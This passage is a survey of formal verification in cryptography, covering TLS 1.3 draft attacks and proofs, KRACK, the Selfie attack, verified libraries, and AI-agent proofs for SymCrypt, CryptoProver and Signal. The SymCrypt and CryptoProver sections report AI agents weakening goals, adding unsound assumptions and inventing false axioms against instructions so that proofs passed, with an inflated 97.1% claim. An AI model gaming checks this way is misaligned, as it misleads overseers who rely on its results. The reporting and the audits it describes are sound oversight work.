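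All this work was in the symbolic model. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later showed that the repaired protocol resists active attackers when implemented with standard, provably secure encryption.

### TLS before version 1.3

TLS began in the mid-1990s as SSL, and version 1.2 appeared in 2008. Academic analysis played little part in the design of these versions. When someone found an attack, the maintainers of the main libraries released a patch, but a lasting fix came only with an extension or the next version. The first proofs for the main parts of TLS came years after release and covered abstract models of certain modes. When researchers examined the protocol in more detail, they found many more attacks.

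Some of the old design choices also made it harder to prove TLS secure. For example, according to the 2016 slides *TLS 1.3*, earlier versions encrypted part of the handshake, the opening exchange that sets up the keys, with the same keys as the traffic that followed. Cryptographers usually require that an attacker be unable to tell a session key from a random string. If part of the handshake is encrypted with the session key, the attacker can test a candidate key by trying to decrypt that part. TLS therefore failed to meet the requirement, although nobody knew of an attack that exploited this.

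In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, began work on TLS 1.3 and asked researchers to analyse it before release. The working group had written 28 drafts by August 2018. A large change could make a proof obsolete within months, and Barbosa and colleagues found machine-checked proofs easier to update than handwritten ones. The working group changed the protocol to make proofs simpler, for instance by using separate keys for different purposes.

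### An attack on a draft

In the basic TLS 1.3 handshake, the client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, where g is a public value in a suitable group. The server picks its own secret y and sends gʸ. Both can compute gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ cannot feasibly do so. The server then signs a hash of the messages so far with the private key that matches its certificate, and each side sends a Finished message, a checksum of the handshake that only someone with the new keys can compute.

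A client that returns later can save time with a pre-shared key (PSK) left over from the earlier session. The server might then ask the client for a certificate of its own partway through the connection. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, had used Tamarin to prove that draft 10 met its main goals in the symbolic model. When they added this proposed form of client authentication, they found an attack:

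1. Alice connects to Mallory's server, and Mallory connects to Bob's. Alice and Mallory now share PSK₁, while Mallory and Bob share PSK₂.
2. Alice resumes her session. Mallory resumes the one with Bob, copying Alice's nonce to Bob and Bob's nonce to Alice. The two handshakes match except for their Finished messages, which Mallory computes separately for each side.
3. Mallory asks Bob for something that requires a client certificate. Bob requests one, and Mallory passes the request to Alice, who signs a hash of her handshake.

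The hash left out the Finished messages, so it was the same for both connections. Mallory could forward Alice's signature to Bob, who would accept Mallory as Alice. As in Lowe's attack, an honest party's valid message was not tied to the session she meant it for.

Draft 11 added the Finished message to what the client signs. Someone had already suggested the change, but the working group had not known that security depended on it.

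### ProVerif and CryptoVerif

Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi, in *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate*, studied draft 18 in both models. For the symbolic analysis, they used ProVerif and gave the attacker more than the usual powers. For example, they modelled a weak hash function as one that maps every input to the same value, so any two inputs collide. They asked ProVerif whether a message stayed secret, added the case behind any attack it found as an exception, and repeated the query until ProVerif proved the property. The list of exceptions then showed exactly which conditions secrecy depended on.

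They also examined features that the working group had since dropped. In "0-RTT" mode, a returning client sends data in its first message. Up to draft 12, the client could sign that data with its certificate. Using ProVerif, they found that a malicious server could decrypt the client's signed data, re-encrypt it with a key it shared with an honest server, and forward it as if the client had sent it there. Draft 13 tied the signature to the pre-shared key.

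An earlier 0-RTT design had a similar flaw, which it shared with Google's QUIC protocol. Several published analyses of QUIC had missed the flaw because none of them considered client authentication. The attack violated none of the security goals they covered, so their proofs could be correct without ruling it out.

Most servers that adopted TLS 1.3 would also keep supporting TLS 1.2, so Bhargavan and colleagues analysed the two together. ProVerif found two ways to forge a TLS 1.3 server's signature, both matching attacks that researchers had already described. One exploited an old form of RSA encryption in TLS 1.2 and the other a weak hash function. Removing these from TLS 1.3 does not stop the attacks if the same server still accepts them in TLS 1.2. ProVerif proved the expected security goals for the basic handshake when both were disabled everywhere.

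CryptoVerif, which works in the computational model, needed more guidance. The researchers left out TLS 1.2 and downgrade attacks, split the protocol into three parts, and joined the three proofs by hand. Their assumptions included unforgeable signatures, collision-resistant hashes, and a form of the claim that gˣʸ is hard to compute. They also had to assume that an encoded group element could never equal a certain other input to the key calculation. Others had independently noticed the problem, and draft 19 changed the calculation so that the assumption was no longer needed.

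### What researchers proved about the near-final design

The widest symbolic study is *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues. They modelled every handshake mode of draft 21 together, with any number of sessions. The draft listed eight required properties. They also published a copy of the standard annotated to show what they had modelled and left out.

| Property | Meaning | Result for draft 21 |
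|---|---|---|
| Same session keys | both sides end up with the same keys | proved |
| Secret session keys | nobody else knows them | proved |
| Peer authentication | the other party is who it claims to be | proved, with a gap described below |
| Unique session keys | no two sessions share keys | proved |
| Forward secrecy | a later theft of long-term keys does not expose old sessions | proved, except in PSK-only mode, where the draft does not claim it |
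| Resistance to impersonation after key theft | stealing Alice's key does not let an attacker pose as others to her | proved |
| Downgrade protection | an attacker cannot force weaker settings or an older version | not fully modelled |
| Protection of identities | the handshake hides who is connecting, within stated limits | not modelled |

Each result holds under exact conditions. For example, session keys are secret if the attacker did not obtain the other party's signing key or either side's secret exponent before the session key was set up, and never obtains either party's pre-shared key. A separate theorem establishes forward secrecy for the modes that exchange fresh exponents, even if the attacker steals the pre-shared keys afterwards.

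The modelling took about three months, most of it spent on intermediate lemmas. With those lemmas, proving everything took about a week, and a single proof could use 100 GB of memory. Tamarin automatically found one proof that was almost a million lines long.

The gap in authentication is that a client can't tell whether the server has accepted its certificate. A server may request a certificate, silently reject it and continue the connection. Suppose the server stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. A client whose certificate was rejected may act as if it were authenticated and send secrets, which go into the log. This behavior did not violate the draft's stated requirements, and the working group decided not to change it. Applications that need confirmation have to provide it themselves.

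Applications must also handle replay in 0-RTT mode, where an attacker can record a client's first message and send it again. Bhargavan and colleagues recommended that servers remember recent messages and reject repeats. In the computational model, *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* shows that the full handshake and the pre-shared-key mode both produce session keys with their intended properties under standard assumptions.

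The models remained useful after publication. TLS 1.3 still sends the name of the website unencrypted in the first message, and an extension called Encrypted Client Hello is meant to hide it. Bhargavan recounts in *Formal Methods for Cryptography* that many early proposals were broken. He and his colleagues added the extension to the ProVerif model from 2017, fixed the flaws behind the attacks they found, and proved that the extension preserved the security of TLS. They also proved that it hid the name, though only under many subtle conditions.

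### KRACK: a key installed twice

WPA2, the standard that long protected most Wi-Fi networks, uses a four-message handshake to agree on a fresh encryption key. Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) proved in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* that the key stays secret and that the two sides authenticate each other. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens (2017) nevertheless showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* how to decrypt WPA2 traffic with an attack they called KRACK.

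The client installs the key when it receives the third message, then sends the fourth as an acknowledgement. Wireless messages often get lost, so an access point that receives no acknowledgement sends the third message again. An attacker can trigger this resend by blocking the fourth message. When the client receives the third message again, it reinstalls the key and resets its packet counter to the starting value.

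WPA2 combines the key with the counter to produce a keystream k, and encrypts a packet p as p ⊕ k, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Resetting the counter makes the client use the same keystream for two packets:

(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

An attacker who knows or can guess p₁ can then work out p₂, without ever learning the key.

Both properties proved in 2005 still held. The proof covered agreement on the key but not its installation, so it did not rule out installing a key twice. The encryption was secure only if no counter value repeated under the same key, and its analysis did not cover installation either. Vendors changed their software so that a repeated message no longer reset the counter.

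In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger built a Tamarin model of the protocol that included retransmission, key installation and counters. The model was detailed enough to reproduce KRACK, and they used it to prove that the patched protocol prevents such attacks.

### Selfie: a client that connects to itself

TLS 1.3 also lets two devices connect without certificates by using a pre-shared key, which is configured in advance. Each device takes knowledge of the key as proof of the other's identity. In *Selfie*, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron (2019) found that this reasoning fails when a device acts as both client and server with the same key.

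Suppose Alice and Bob are two such devices. Alice opens a connection to Bob, but an attacker intercepts her messages and sends them back to Alice's own server. The server has the key, so the handshake succeeds. Alice's client now treats the connection as one to Bob, although Bob has received nothing. If it sends a request for Bob to delete his copy of a file, Alice's server may delete hers instead. The attacker only has to redirect messages and never learns the key. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack with OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library.

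The proofs had assumed that each pre-shared key belongs to one client and one server. Two devices that share a key and switch roles break that assumption, even if nobody else has the key. Drucker and Gueron traced the attack to this gap in the models.

The IETF responded with *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (2022), which explicitly states the assumption that exactly one client and one server know each key and that they never switch roles. A device that acts as both client and server must use a different key for each role. The protocol cannot check whether an administrator has followed this rule.

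## Verified cryptographic code in browsers and operating systems

The TLS proofs assume that each computer correctly computes gˣʸ, hashes and signatures. Browsers and operating systems use a cryptographic library such as OpenSSL or Google's BoringSSL for this work, and these libraries can have bugs. Barbosa and colleagues mention an arithmetic bug in OpenSSL that let attackers recover an entire secret key. They also mention a faster version of an encryption routine that nearly shipped even though it would have let attackers forge messages.

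### Why these routines suit proof

Cryptographic routines are short compared with an operating system, and a published standard defines mathematically what each one computes. The definition rarely changes, so a proof stays useful for years.

The routines are also hard to write correctly. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019) reports that for decades the only fast implementations were those in which experts had written out each step by hand. Each new prime number or type of processor needed another version. Some faults affect so few inputs that random tests almost never find them.

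A proof of functional correctness does not show that the standard's cipher is secure, and in *EverCrypt* Protzenko, Parno and colleagues make no such claim for their verified library.

### A worked example: five limbs and a carry

Curve25519, an elliptic curve that many TLS connections use to agree on a key, needs arithmetic modulo the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Most processors handle 64 bits at a time, so programs split each number into five parts, called limbs:

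x = x₀ + 2⁵¹x₁ + 2¹⁰²x₂ + 2¹⁵³x₃ + 2²⁰⁴x₄.

A limb normally needs only 51 of its 64 bits. The spare bits let the program add several numbers before carrying from one limb to the next, which saves time.

To multiply x by y, the program multiplies every limb of x by every limb of y and adds up the products in columns, one for each power of two. Some products belong to 2²⁵⁵ or higher. Since 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by p, the program multiplies those products by 19 and adds them to a lower column. The lowest column is

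c₀ = x₀y₀ + 19(x₁y₄ + x₂y₃ + x₃y₂ + x₄y₁).

This column can grow the largest, because it has the most products with a factor of 19. It amounts to 1 + 4 × 19 = 77 products. If every limb is below 2⁵², each product is below 2¹⁰⁴, so

c₀ < 77 × 2¹⁰⁴ < 2⁷ × 2¹⁰⁴ = 2¹¹¹,

which fits in a 128-bit variable.

The program then keeps the low 51 bits of each column and carries the rest into the next. The carry out of c₀ is below 2¹¹¹ / 2⁵¹ = 2⁶⁰, so it fits in 64 bits. The carry out of the top column has weight 2²⁵⁵, so the program multiplies it by 19 and adds it to the lowest limb. That limb may now be too big, so the program carries from it to the second limb, and then from the second to the third. Every limb of the result is then at most 2⁵¹, so the result can be used directly in another multiplication.

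The limit of 2⁵² on the inputs is easy to exceed. Adding a number to itself without carrying doubles every limb, and after four doublings the limbs can approach 2⁵⁵. The columns still fit in 128 bits, since 77 × 2¹¹⁰ is below 2¹¹⁷. But the carry out of c₀ can now exceed 2⁶⁵, so a 64-bit variable silently drops its top bits, which a programmer who checked only the columns would miss.

A missing final carry is harder to find by testing. *Fiat Cryptography* (Chlipala, 2022) includes code for squaring a number in this representation. Its last carry is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 only if the second-lowest limb was within 400 of 2⁵¹. With random inputs, that happens less than once in five trillion runs. If a programmer left this carry out, ten million random tests would have less than one chance in 500,000 of exposing the mistake, but an attacker could search for inputs that trigger it.

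A similar mistake occurred in OpenSSL's code for P-256, another widely used curve. According to comments in the code, certain steps could not overflow. Erbsen and colleagues quote the discussion in which the developers found that both the comments and the first attempted fix were wrong.

### Generating the code: Fiat Cryptography

Fiat Cryptography, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generates such code automatically. Its developers wrote algorithms for multiplying, carrying and reducing that work for any number of limbs, and proved them correct in Rocq for integers of unlimited size. A user supplies the prime and the limb sizes. Rocq fills these in and simplifies the algorithm to a sequence of basic operations, with no loops or lists. A compiler that the team proved correct then works out the range of every intermediate value, much as in the example above, and chooses a variable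 large enough to hold it.

The theorem covers the arithmetic as expressed in the compiler's internal language. Users still have to trust both the C compiler and the program that prints the result as C. Protzenko and colleagues note that the Fiat team encountered C compilers that crashed on the generated code or produced binaries that gave wrong answers.

The whole library has about 38,000 lines, and a new prime needs very little extra code. To demonstrate this, the team collected about 80 primes from a mailing list on elliptic curves and generated arithmetic for them. Nobody needs to trust the script that chooses the parameters, because a bad choice can make the code slow or stop it from compiling but cannot make it wrong.

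Google adopted the generated code for Curve25519 and P-256 in BoringSSL, which Chrome and Android use. In 2019, Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of browsers' secure web connections used it. By 2022, Chlipala put the figure at probably over 95%. Both estimates come from the code's developers. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) still cites BoringSSL as the main example of Fiat's deployment.

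### Writing code and proof together: HACL*, Vale and EverCrypt

The HACL* library is instead written in F*, a language in which a function comes with a contract, and the SMT solver Z3 checks most of the proof that the function meets it. For example, the contract for five-limb multiplication requires that the two inputs either are the same array or do not overlap. It guarantees that the function changes only the output array and leaves the correct product there. A tool then removes the proofs and translates the rest into C.

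Vale does the same for assembly code, which can use special processor instructions that ordinary C cannot. EverCrypt combines the two and picks the fastest version that the user's processor supports. All versions of a routine return identical results because the developers proved that each one meets the same specification.

EverCrypt has over 124,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs, from which its tools produce 29,000 lines of C and 14,000 of assembly. People have to check about 8,000 lines of specification. One team member translates the standard into F*, others compare the translation with the original, and the team runs it on published test cases. Protzenko and colleagues claim that EverCrypt's guarantees would have prevented 23 of the 24 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL's cryptographic library between January 2016 and May 2019.

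Developers long assumed that verified code would be slow. Barbosa and colleagues tested this by timing implementations of Curve25519 on one Intel processor and comparing them with donna64, a fast unverified C program. The table shows some of their results.

| Implementation | Verified | Language | Faster than donna64 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EverCrypt | yes | C and assembly | 25.9% |
| precomp | no | assembly | 25.8% |
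| sandy2x | no | assembly | 11.2% |
| HACL* | yes | C | 8.7% |
| Fiat Cryptography | yes | C | 5.4% |

Such rankings depend on the routine and change over time. In 2026 benchmarks by Ho and colleagues, HACL* was competitive with OpenSSL on the common cipher AES-GCM but much slower than newer verified code on the hash function SHA-3.

Firefox, Python and the WireGuard VPN all use code from HACL*. EverCrypt's automatic selection between versions was less successful, because companies that adopted the library often kept their own unverified code for detecting processor features. Ho and colleagues also report that product engineers are wary of generated code because they have to maintain it.

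### Proving code already in production: AWS-LC

Engineers can avoid that problem by verifying the code that a product already uses. Amazon does this for AWS-LC, the cryptographic library behind many of its services. The verified code includes ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. Proofs in the proof assistant HOL Light show that the core assembly routines are functionally correct. For the surrounding C code, a tool called CBMC proves only memory safety and the absence of integer overflow. A C function could therefore combine correct routines in the wrong order and still have both of those properties.

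The proofs do not slow the code down, because they do not change it. In the 2026 benchmarks, AWS-LC's SHA-3 ran about 8% faster than Microsoft's unverified C.

Apple has verified C implementations of ML-KEM and of ML-DSA, a related signature standard. It has also proved that its assembly routines for Arm processors are equivalent to the C code they replace. One of its tools cannot handle messages of arbitrary length in ML-DSA, so Apple relies on thorough testing for that case.

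### Timing leaks

Correct code can still leak secrets through how long it takes to run. Suppose a server checks a 16-byte authentication code one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who can measure the delay precisely tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest, and moves on to the second. The attack needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. The comparison always returns the right answer, so a proof of functional correctness does not rule out this attack.

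The usual defence is secret independence, which programmers call constant-time code. Secret values must never affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program accesses. If T(p, s) is the sequence of instructions and addresses for a public input p and a secret s, the requirement is

T(p, s) = T(p, s′) for all secrets s and s′.

The running time may still depend on public values, such as the length of a message.

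HACL* gives secrets a type that the program cannot branch on or use as an array index. EverCrypt extends this guarantee to Vale's assembly code and also keeps secrets out of instructions whose speed depends on their inputs, such as division. Fiat Cryptography's internal language contains only operations that normally take the same time for any input.

An optimising compiler can break a guarantee about C code by reintroducing a branch the programmer avoided. Verifying the assembly removes this problem, but the model used in the proof may still omit other leaks. Attacks such as Spectre exploit the way a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early, leaving traces of secrets even when it discards the results. Attackers can also measure a device's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation.

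Avoiding branches makes code harder to read and easier to get wrong. While verifying FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM, Ho and colleagues found a bug in a function that should return 0xFF if two lists are equal and 0 otherwise. The function combined all the differences into a 16-bit number d, subtracted 1 using 32-bit arithmetic, shifted the result right and kept the last 8 bits. If the lists were equal, d was 0, and subtracting 1 wrapped around to 0xFFFFFFFF, which gave 0xFF. But the code shifted by 8 places instead of 16. If d was 0x8000, d − 1 was 0x7FFF, and the function returned 0x7F when it should have returned 0. Decrypting an invalid message could then return a value that depended on a secret.

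### SymCrypt: proofs by AI agents

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows and in Microsoft's Azure Linux. Microsoft is gradually moving it from C and assembly to Rust, a language whose compiler controls which parts of a program may change a piece of memory. The tool Aeneas relies on these rules to translate Rust into Lean without pointers. For instance, a Rust function that changes a number in place becomes a Lean function that returns the new number. Proofs in Lean then show that the code meets its specification and never stops with a run-time error.

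Ho and colleagues report 237,160 lines of Lean for 16,680 lines of Rust. Only part of that Rust is in use. About 7,400 lines of it implement algorithms that SymCrypt does not distribute, and almost 2,000 are models of processor instructions that exist only for the proofs. The remaining 7,300 or so implement SHA-3, ML-KEM and AES, and include some experimental versions.

AI agents wrote most of the proofs, which take up about 125,000 lines of Lean, while people concentrated on the specifications and the main theorems. The core specifications take up 2,827 lines and follow the standards almost line by line. The team tested them on official examples and proved further properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption. The agents sometimes added unsound assumptions or weakened a goal to make a proof pass, so people had to read the theorem statements carefully.

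One proof attempt exposed a bug in SHA-3 code that produces output in several pieces. If a piece began partway through a 64-bit word, the program wrote the next whole words at the start of the output, overwriting bytes it had just written. The agent could not finish the proof for that case, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers had independently found the same bug by comparing implementations on test inputs.

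Another proof showed that a loop in ML-KEM cannot run forever. The loop reads pseudorandom numbers between 0 and 4,095 and keeps those below 3,329 until it has enough. The numbers come from repeatedly applying a permutation to a block of 1,600 bits. Since a permutation of a finite set eventually returns to its starting point, the stream must repeat. The starting block contains many zeros, which the loop accepts, so the loop has enough numbers after a few repetitions. An agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in under an hour. The bound it proves is astronomically large, so it isn't useful for estimating how long a user might wait.

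The verified Rust was 30–40% faster than SymCrypt's C for the main ML-KEM operations and 8% faster for SHA-3, but about 40% slower for the most common version of SHA-2. Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying code from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust. The guarantee depends on the correctness of the Rust compiler, Aeneas, and hand-written models of some library functions and processor instructions. It does not cover timing leaks, which Microsoft tests for separately in the compiled binaries.

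### CryptoProver

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, describe CryptoProver, a system that directs an AI agent to verify existing Rust code. They applied it to curve25519-dalek, a Curve25519 library that Signal uses. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in AI model fees. An earlier verification of the same library took three people five months.

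The two efforts are not directly comparable, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. People gave CryptoProver the contracts for the library's public functions, the order of the proofs, and a trusted library with 48 axioms, which included facts about field arithmetic that the agent could use without proving. The agent wrote the intermediate specifications and proofs that connected these facts to the contracts. The five months also measure calendar time rather than hours worked, and Sun and colleagues had tuned their system on the library being verified.

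An earlier version of CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library, but an audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of these axioms were false for some inputs. Under one of them, any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve. The instructions had forbidden new axioms, but nothing enforced the rule. CryptoProver now automatically rejects new axioms, changed specifications and proofs that break other parts of the library. After a fresh start, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

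CryptoProver also verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher in 15 minutes for $4.14. People wrote the specification from the published standard. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions. Neither of CryptoProver's results covers timing leaks.

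## Signal's encryption library, proved down to machine code

Signal is a messaging app that encrypts each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient can read it. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol. Signal implements the protocol in an open-source library, libsignal, which must combine keys in the right order and delete them at the right time. A mistake there can expose messages even if the protocol is well designed and the ciphers are correct. Proofs about a protocol's design, like those for TLS 1.3, and proofs about individual ciphers and curves do not cover this code.

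Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents had proved Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. The agents are part of AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind system.

### How two phones agree on a first key

PQXDH (post-quantum extended Diffie–Hellman) sets up a shared key between two people who may never be online at the same time. Suppose Alice wants to write to Bob, whose phone is off. Bob's phone has already uploaded several public keys to Signal's server: a long-term identity key, a medium-term key that it replaces regularly, a stock of single-use keys, and keys for Kyber, the method later standardised as ML-KEM. The phone signed the medium-term and Kyber keys with the identity key.

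Alice's phone downloads one key of each kind, checks the signatures and generates a fresh key pair. It then computes four shared secrets in the same way as the gˣʸ of TLS:

| Secret | Alice's key | Bob's key |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | identity | medium-term |
| S₂ | fresh | identity |
| S₃ | fresh | medium-term |
| S₄ | fresh | single-use |

With Bob's Kyber key, the phone also produces a random secret S₅ and a ciphertext from which only Bob can recover it. The first key of the conversation is

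K = H(S₁, S₂, S₃, S₄, S₅),

where H is a one-way function. Alice sends her public keys and the Kyber ciphertext along with her first message, and Bob's phone computes the same K when it comes online. If the server has run out of single-use keys, both sides leave out S₄.

Apart from Bob, only someone with Alice's identity key can compute S₁, so Bob knows the message comes from her. S₂ gives Alice the same assurance about Bob. Both phones delete the private halves of the fresh and single-use keys, so a thief who steals the identity keys later cannot recompute K.

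S₅ protects against an attacker who records messages today to decrypt them once a large quantum computer exists. Such a machine could work out x from gˣ and so recover the first four secrets, but nobody knows how it could recover S₅. The signatures and identity keys are still classical, so authentication in PQXDH still depends on a classical assumption, as Libnanews' *Signal* notes. An attacker who had the machine during the key agreement could impersonate someone.

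### How the keys change during a conversation

Signal encrypts every message with a different key. The sender's phone holds a chain key cₙ and computes

(mₙ, cₙ₊₁) = H(cₙ).

Signal encrypts message n with the message key mₙ, replaces the chain key cₙ with cₙ₊₁, and deletes the old values. Someone who steals cₙ₊₁ cannot work backwards to read message n, but can compute every later key in the chain.

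A second mechanism limits that damage. When the conversation changes direction, the phone that replies generates a new key pair, sends the public half, and mixes a new shared secret into the chain. A thief who copied the keys once does not know the new private key and soon loses access, unless they can still read the phone's memory and copy the new keys too. The two mechanisms form the Double Ratchet, named after a wheel that turns only one way.

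In October 2025, Signal announced a third mechanism, based on ML-KEM, to protect later messages against quantum computers. The main difficulty was the size of the keys: an ML-KEM-768 public key takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for Curve25519, so attaching one to every reply would be wasteful. Signal instead sends the key in pieces over many messages. At 32 bytes per message, for example, a key would need 37 messages. The pieces carry redundant information, so the recipient can rebuild the key from any large enough set of them, and an attacker gains little by blocking one particular message.

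The Triple Ratchet runs the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet (SPQR) alongside the Double Ratchet and derives each message key from both, so an attacker has to break both. Brian LaMacchia, a cryptography engineer who oversaw Microsoft's post-quantum transition, called it "a solid, thoughtful improvement" in a report that SoylentNews reprinted.

### Proofs about the design

Ratchets are hard for automatic tools to verify because each message adds new keys, and an attacker may steal any of them at any point. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) announced that the protocol analyser Verifpal could finally verify a three-message model of Signal's older design against an active attacker. The developer did not claim a new research result, having analysed a similar model with ProVerif in 2016. In 2021, researchers used the DY* framework to prove the older design secure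 in the symbolic model for any number of messages. Others proved its security by hand in the computational model and found no major flaws.

When Signal published PQXDH in 2023, the verification company Cryspen helped analyse it with ProVerif and CryptoVerif. The analysis found weaknesses in the written specification, though none that an attacker could exploit in Signal's app.

One weakness was that Bob's signatures did not state what kind of key they covered. If an elliptic-curve key could pass for a Kyber key, a malicious server could send Alice the elliptic-curve key instead, with a valid signature. She would then compute S₅ from a key not meant for that purpose. In libsignal the two kinds of key have different formats, so the swap fails, but another developer following the specification could have chosen formats that overlapped.

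The other weakness affected the Kyber step. Suppose an attacker has stolen one of Bob's post-quantum private keys and arranges for Alice to use the matching public key. The attacker can then:

1. recover S₅ from Alice's ciphertext,
2. encrypt the same S₅ with a different public key of Bob's, whose private half is still safe, and
3. forward that ciphertext to Bob.

Alice and Bob agree on K, but Bob believes that an uncompromised key protected S₅. The usual security definition for methods like Kyber does not rule this out. Kyber itself prevents it because its shared secret depends on the public key, so nobody can reuse the secret with another key. The researchers had to define this extra property and prove that Kyber has it. Signal then revised the specification, and the researchers proved the changes secure.

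Signal brought in formal analysis from the start of SPQR's design. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* also describes proofs about the code. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, and the proofs run automatically whenever Signal's engineers change the library. They raise an error if a change breaks an expected invariant and could crash the program. The proofs cover only the core of the SPQR code, and Cryspen said verifying the full Signal codebase was still some way off.

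Signal also uses a verified implementation of ML-KEM, according to Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*. While verifying it, he and his colleagues discovered KyberSlash, a timing leak in several other implementations. Those implementations performed divisions that took more or less time depending on secret values.

Proofs of this kind depend on a faithful translation from Rust. Symbolic Software's *Applied Cryptography* links to five demonstration exploits against cryptographic code whose F* translation, produced by hax, behaved differently from the Rust that ran. These exploits are a good reason to want a proof about the compiled program, though they do not show that Signal is vulnerable.

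### Signal Shot

On 20 April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the protocol and the complete Signal app in Lean. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that DeepMind's researchers acknowledged getting a head start from this earlier work, which had verified smaller portions of the code.

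According to Lean (2026), a set of slides from June, generating proof obligations automatically from code had still not scaled in proof assistants, including Rocq and Lean. The slides also describe Kraken, a Lean model of the x64 processors used in most laptops and servers. Andres Erbsen, who had worked on Fiat Cryptography and was now at Google, had reduced the scaling problem to a minimal challenge for others to attempt.

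### How AlphaProof Code built the proof

DeepMind's team chose a version of libsignal compiled for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture that most phones use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, people first set the scope and wrote instructions for different kinds of agent to draft specifications, write proofs and coordinate the others.

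Agents then wrote a model of the machine in Lean, covering instructions, registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes. In a model of this kind, the instruction that adds registers x1 and x2 and stores the result in x0 becomes

x0′ = (x1 + x2) mod 2⁶⁴,

together with the rule that the processor moves on to the instruction 4 bytes later. At this point the team had proved nothing about Signal, but every later result depended on these definitions. Lean cannot tell whether they match a real chip, so engineers usually run such a model and a real processor on the same inputs and compare the results.

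Researchers and several AI models then translated Signal's security goals into Lean specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The goals include keeping messages secret, authenticating the two parties, and protecting messages sent before and after a device is temporarily compromised. The reasoning about the protocol took about 1.2 million lines of Lean.

Agents running on the model Gemini 4 Carbon then connected this reasoning to the binary, which took another 5.3 million lines of proof. Machine code needs so much proof because the compiler has replaced every variable with registers and memory addresses. For the step that computes mₙ and cₙ₊₁ from cₙ, for example, a proof has to follow the bytes of cₙ through each copy, show that the call to H receives exactly those bytes, and show that the results end up in the right place without overwriting anything the program still needs.

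The two parts add up to 6.5 million lines, although the summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement puts the total only at over three million. Libnanews puts the part that people have to trust, the specifications and the description of the machine, at about 26,000 lines, which would be one line for every 250 lines of proof. Those 26,000 lines are still a lot to read, more than three times the 8,000 lines of specification behind EverCrypt.

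In the last stage, agents audited the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine, or about 65,000 lines if that means 1% of the Lean. Lean had already checked the proofs, so the remaining risk lay in the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements. Agents can miss problems in these, and in the CryptoProver project an agent had invented false axioms. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri told Wired his team did not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which would be like letting it write its own exams.

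The project took four weeks, not counting the earlier work the team built on. Google has not disclosed what the project cost.

### Deciding what to prove

DeepMind's researchers spent more effort on specifications than on proofs. Their main lesson, which Tom's Hardware quotes from the technical paper, was that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove."

In PQXDH, for example, K is secret only from an attacker who has not stolen certain keys at certain times, as with the session keys of TLS 1.3. The specification must therefore list the thefts it excludes. The theorem is false if the list omits a theft that would reveal K, and it guarantees very little if the list is too long. An agent can spend days on a proof without discovering that the statement was too weak to be useful.

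The researchers also called writing specifications against real code "a stress test for the literature". Papers about protocols usually omit details that a program has to handle, such as messages that arrive out of order, and a property that holds in the paper's model may need extra conditions to hold for the program.

### Two old bugs

The team put two real bugs that Signal had already fixed back into an isolated copy of the code to test whether the specifications could distinguish good code from bad. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the old versions could not be verified, which would be a weaker result than a proof of insecurity.

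The test rules out a specification so weak that every program would satisfy it. It does much less to rule out contradictory assumptions, because the agents could use a contradiction to prove both that the current code is secure and that the altered code is not. The test also covers only two known bugs, so the specifications may still miss other kinds of flaw. The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the current code it examined.

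### Outside the proof

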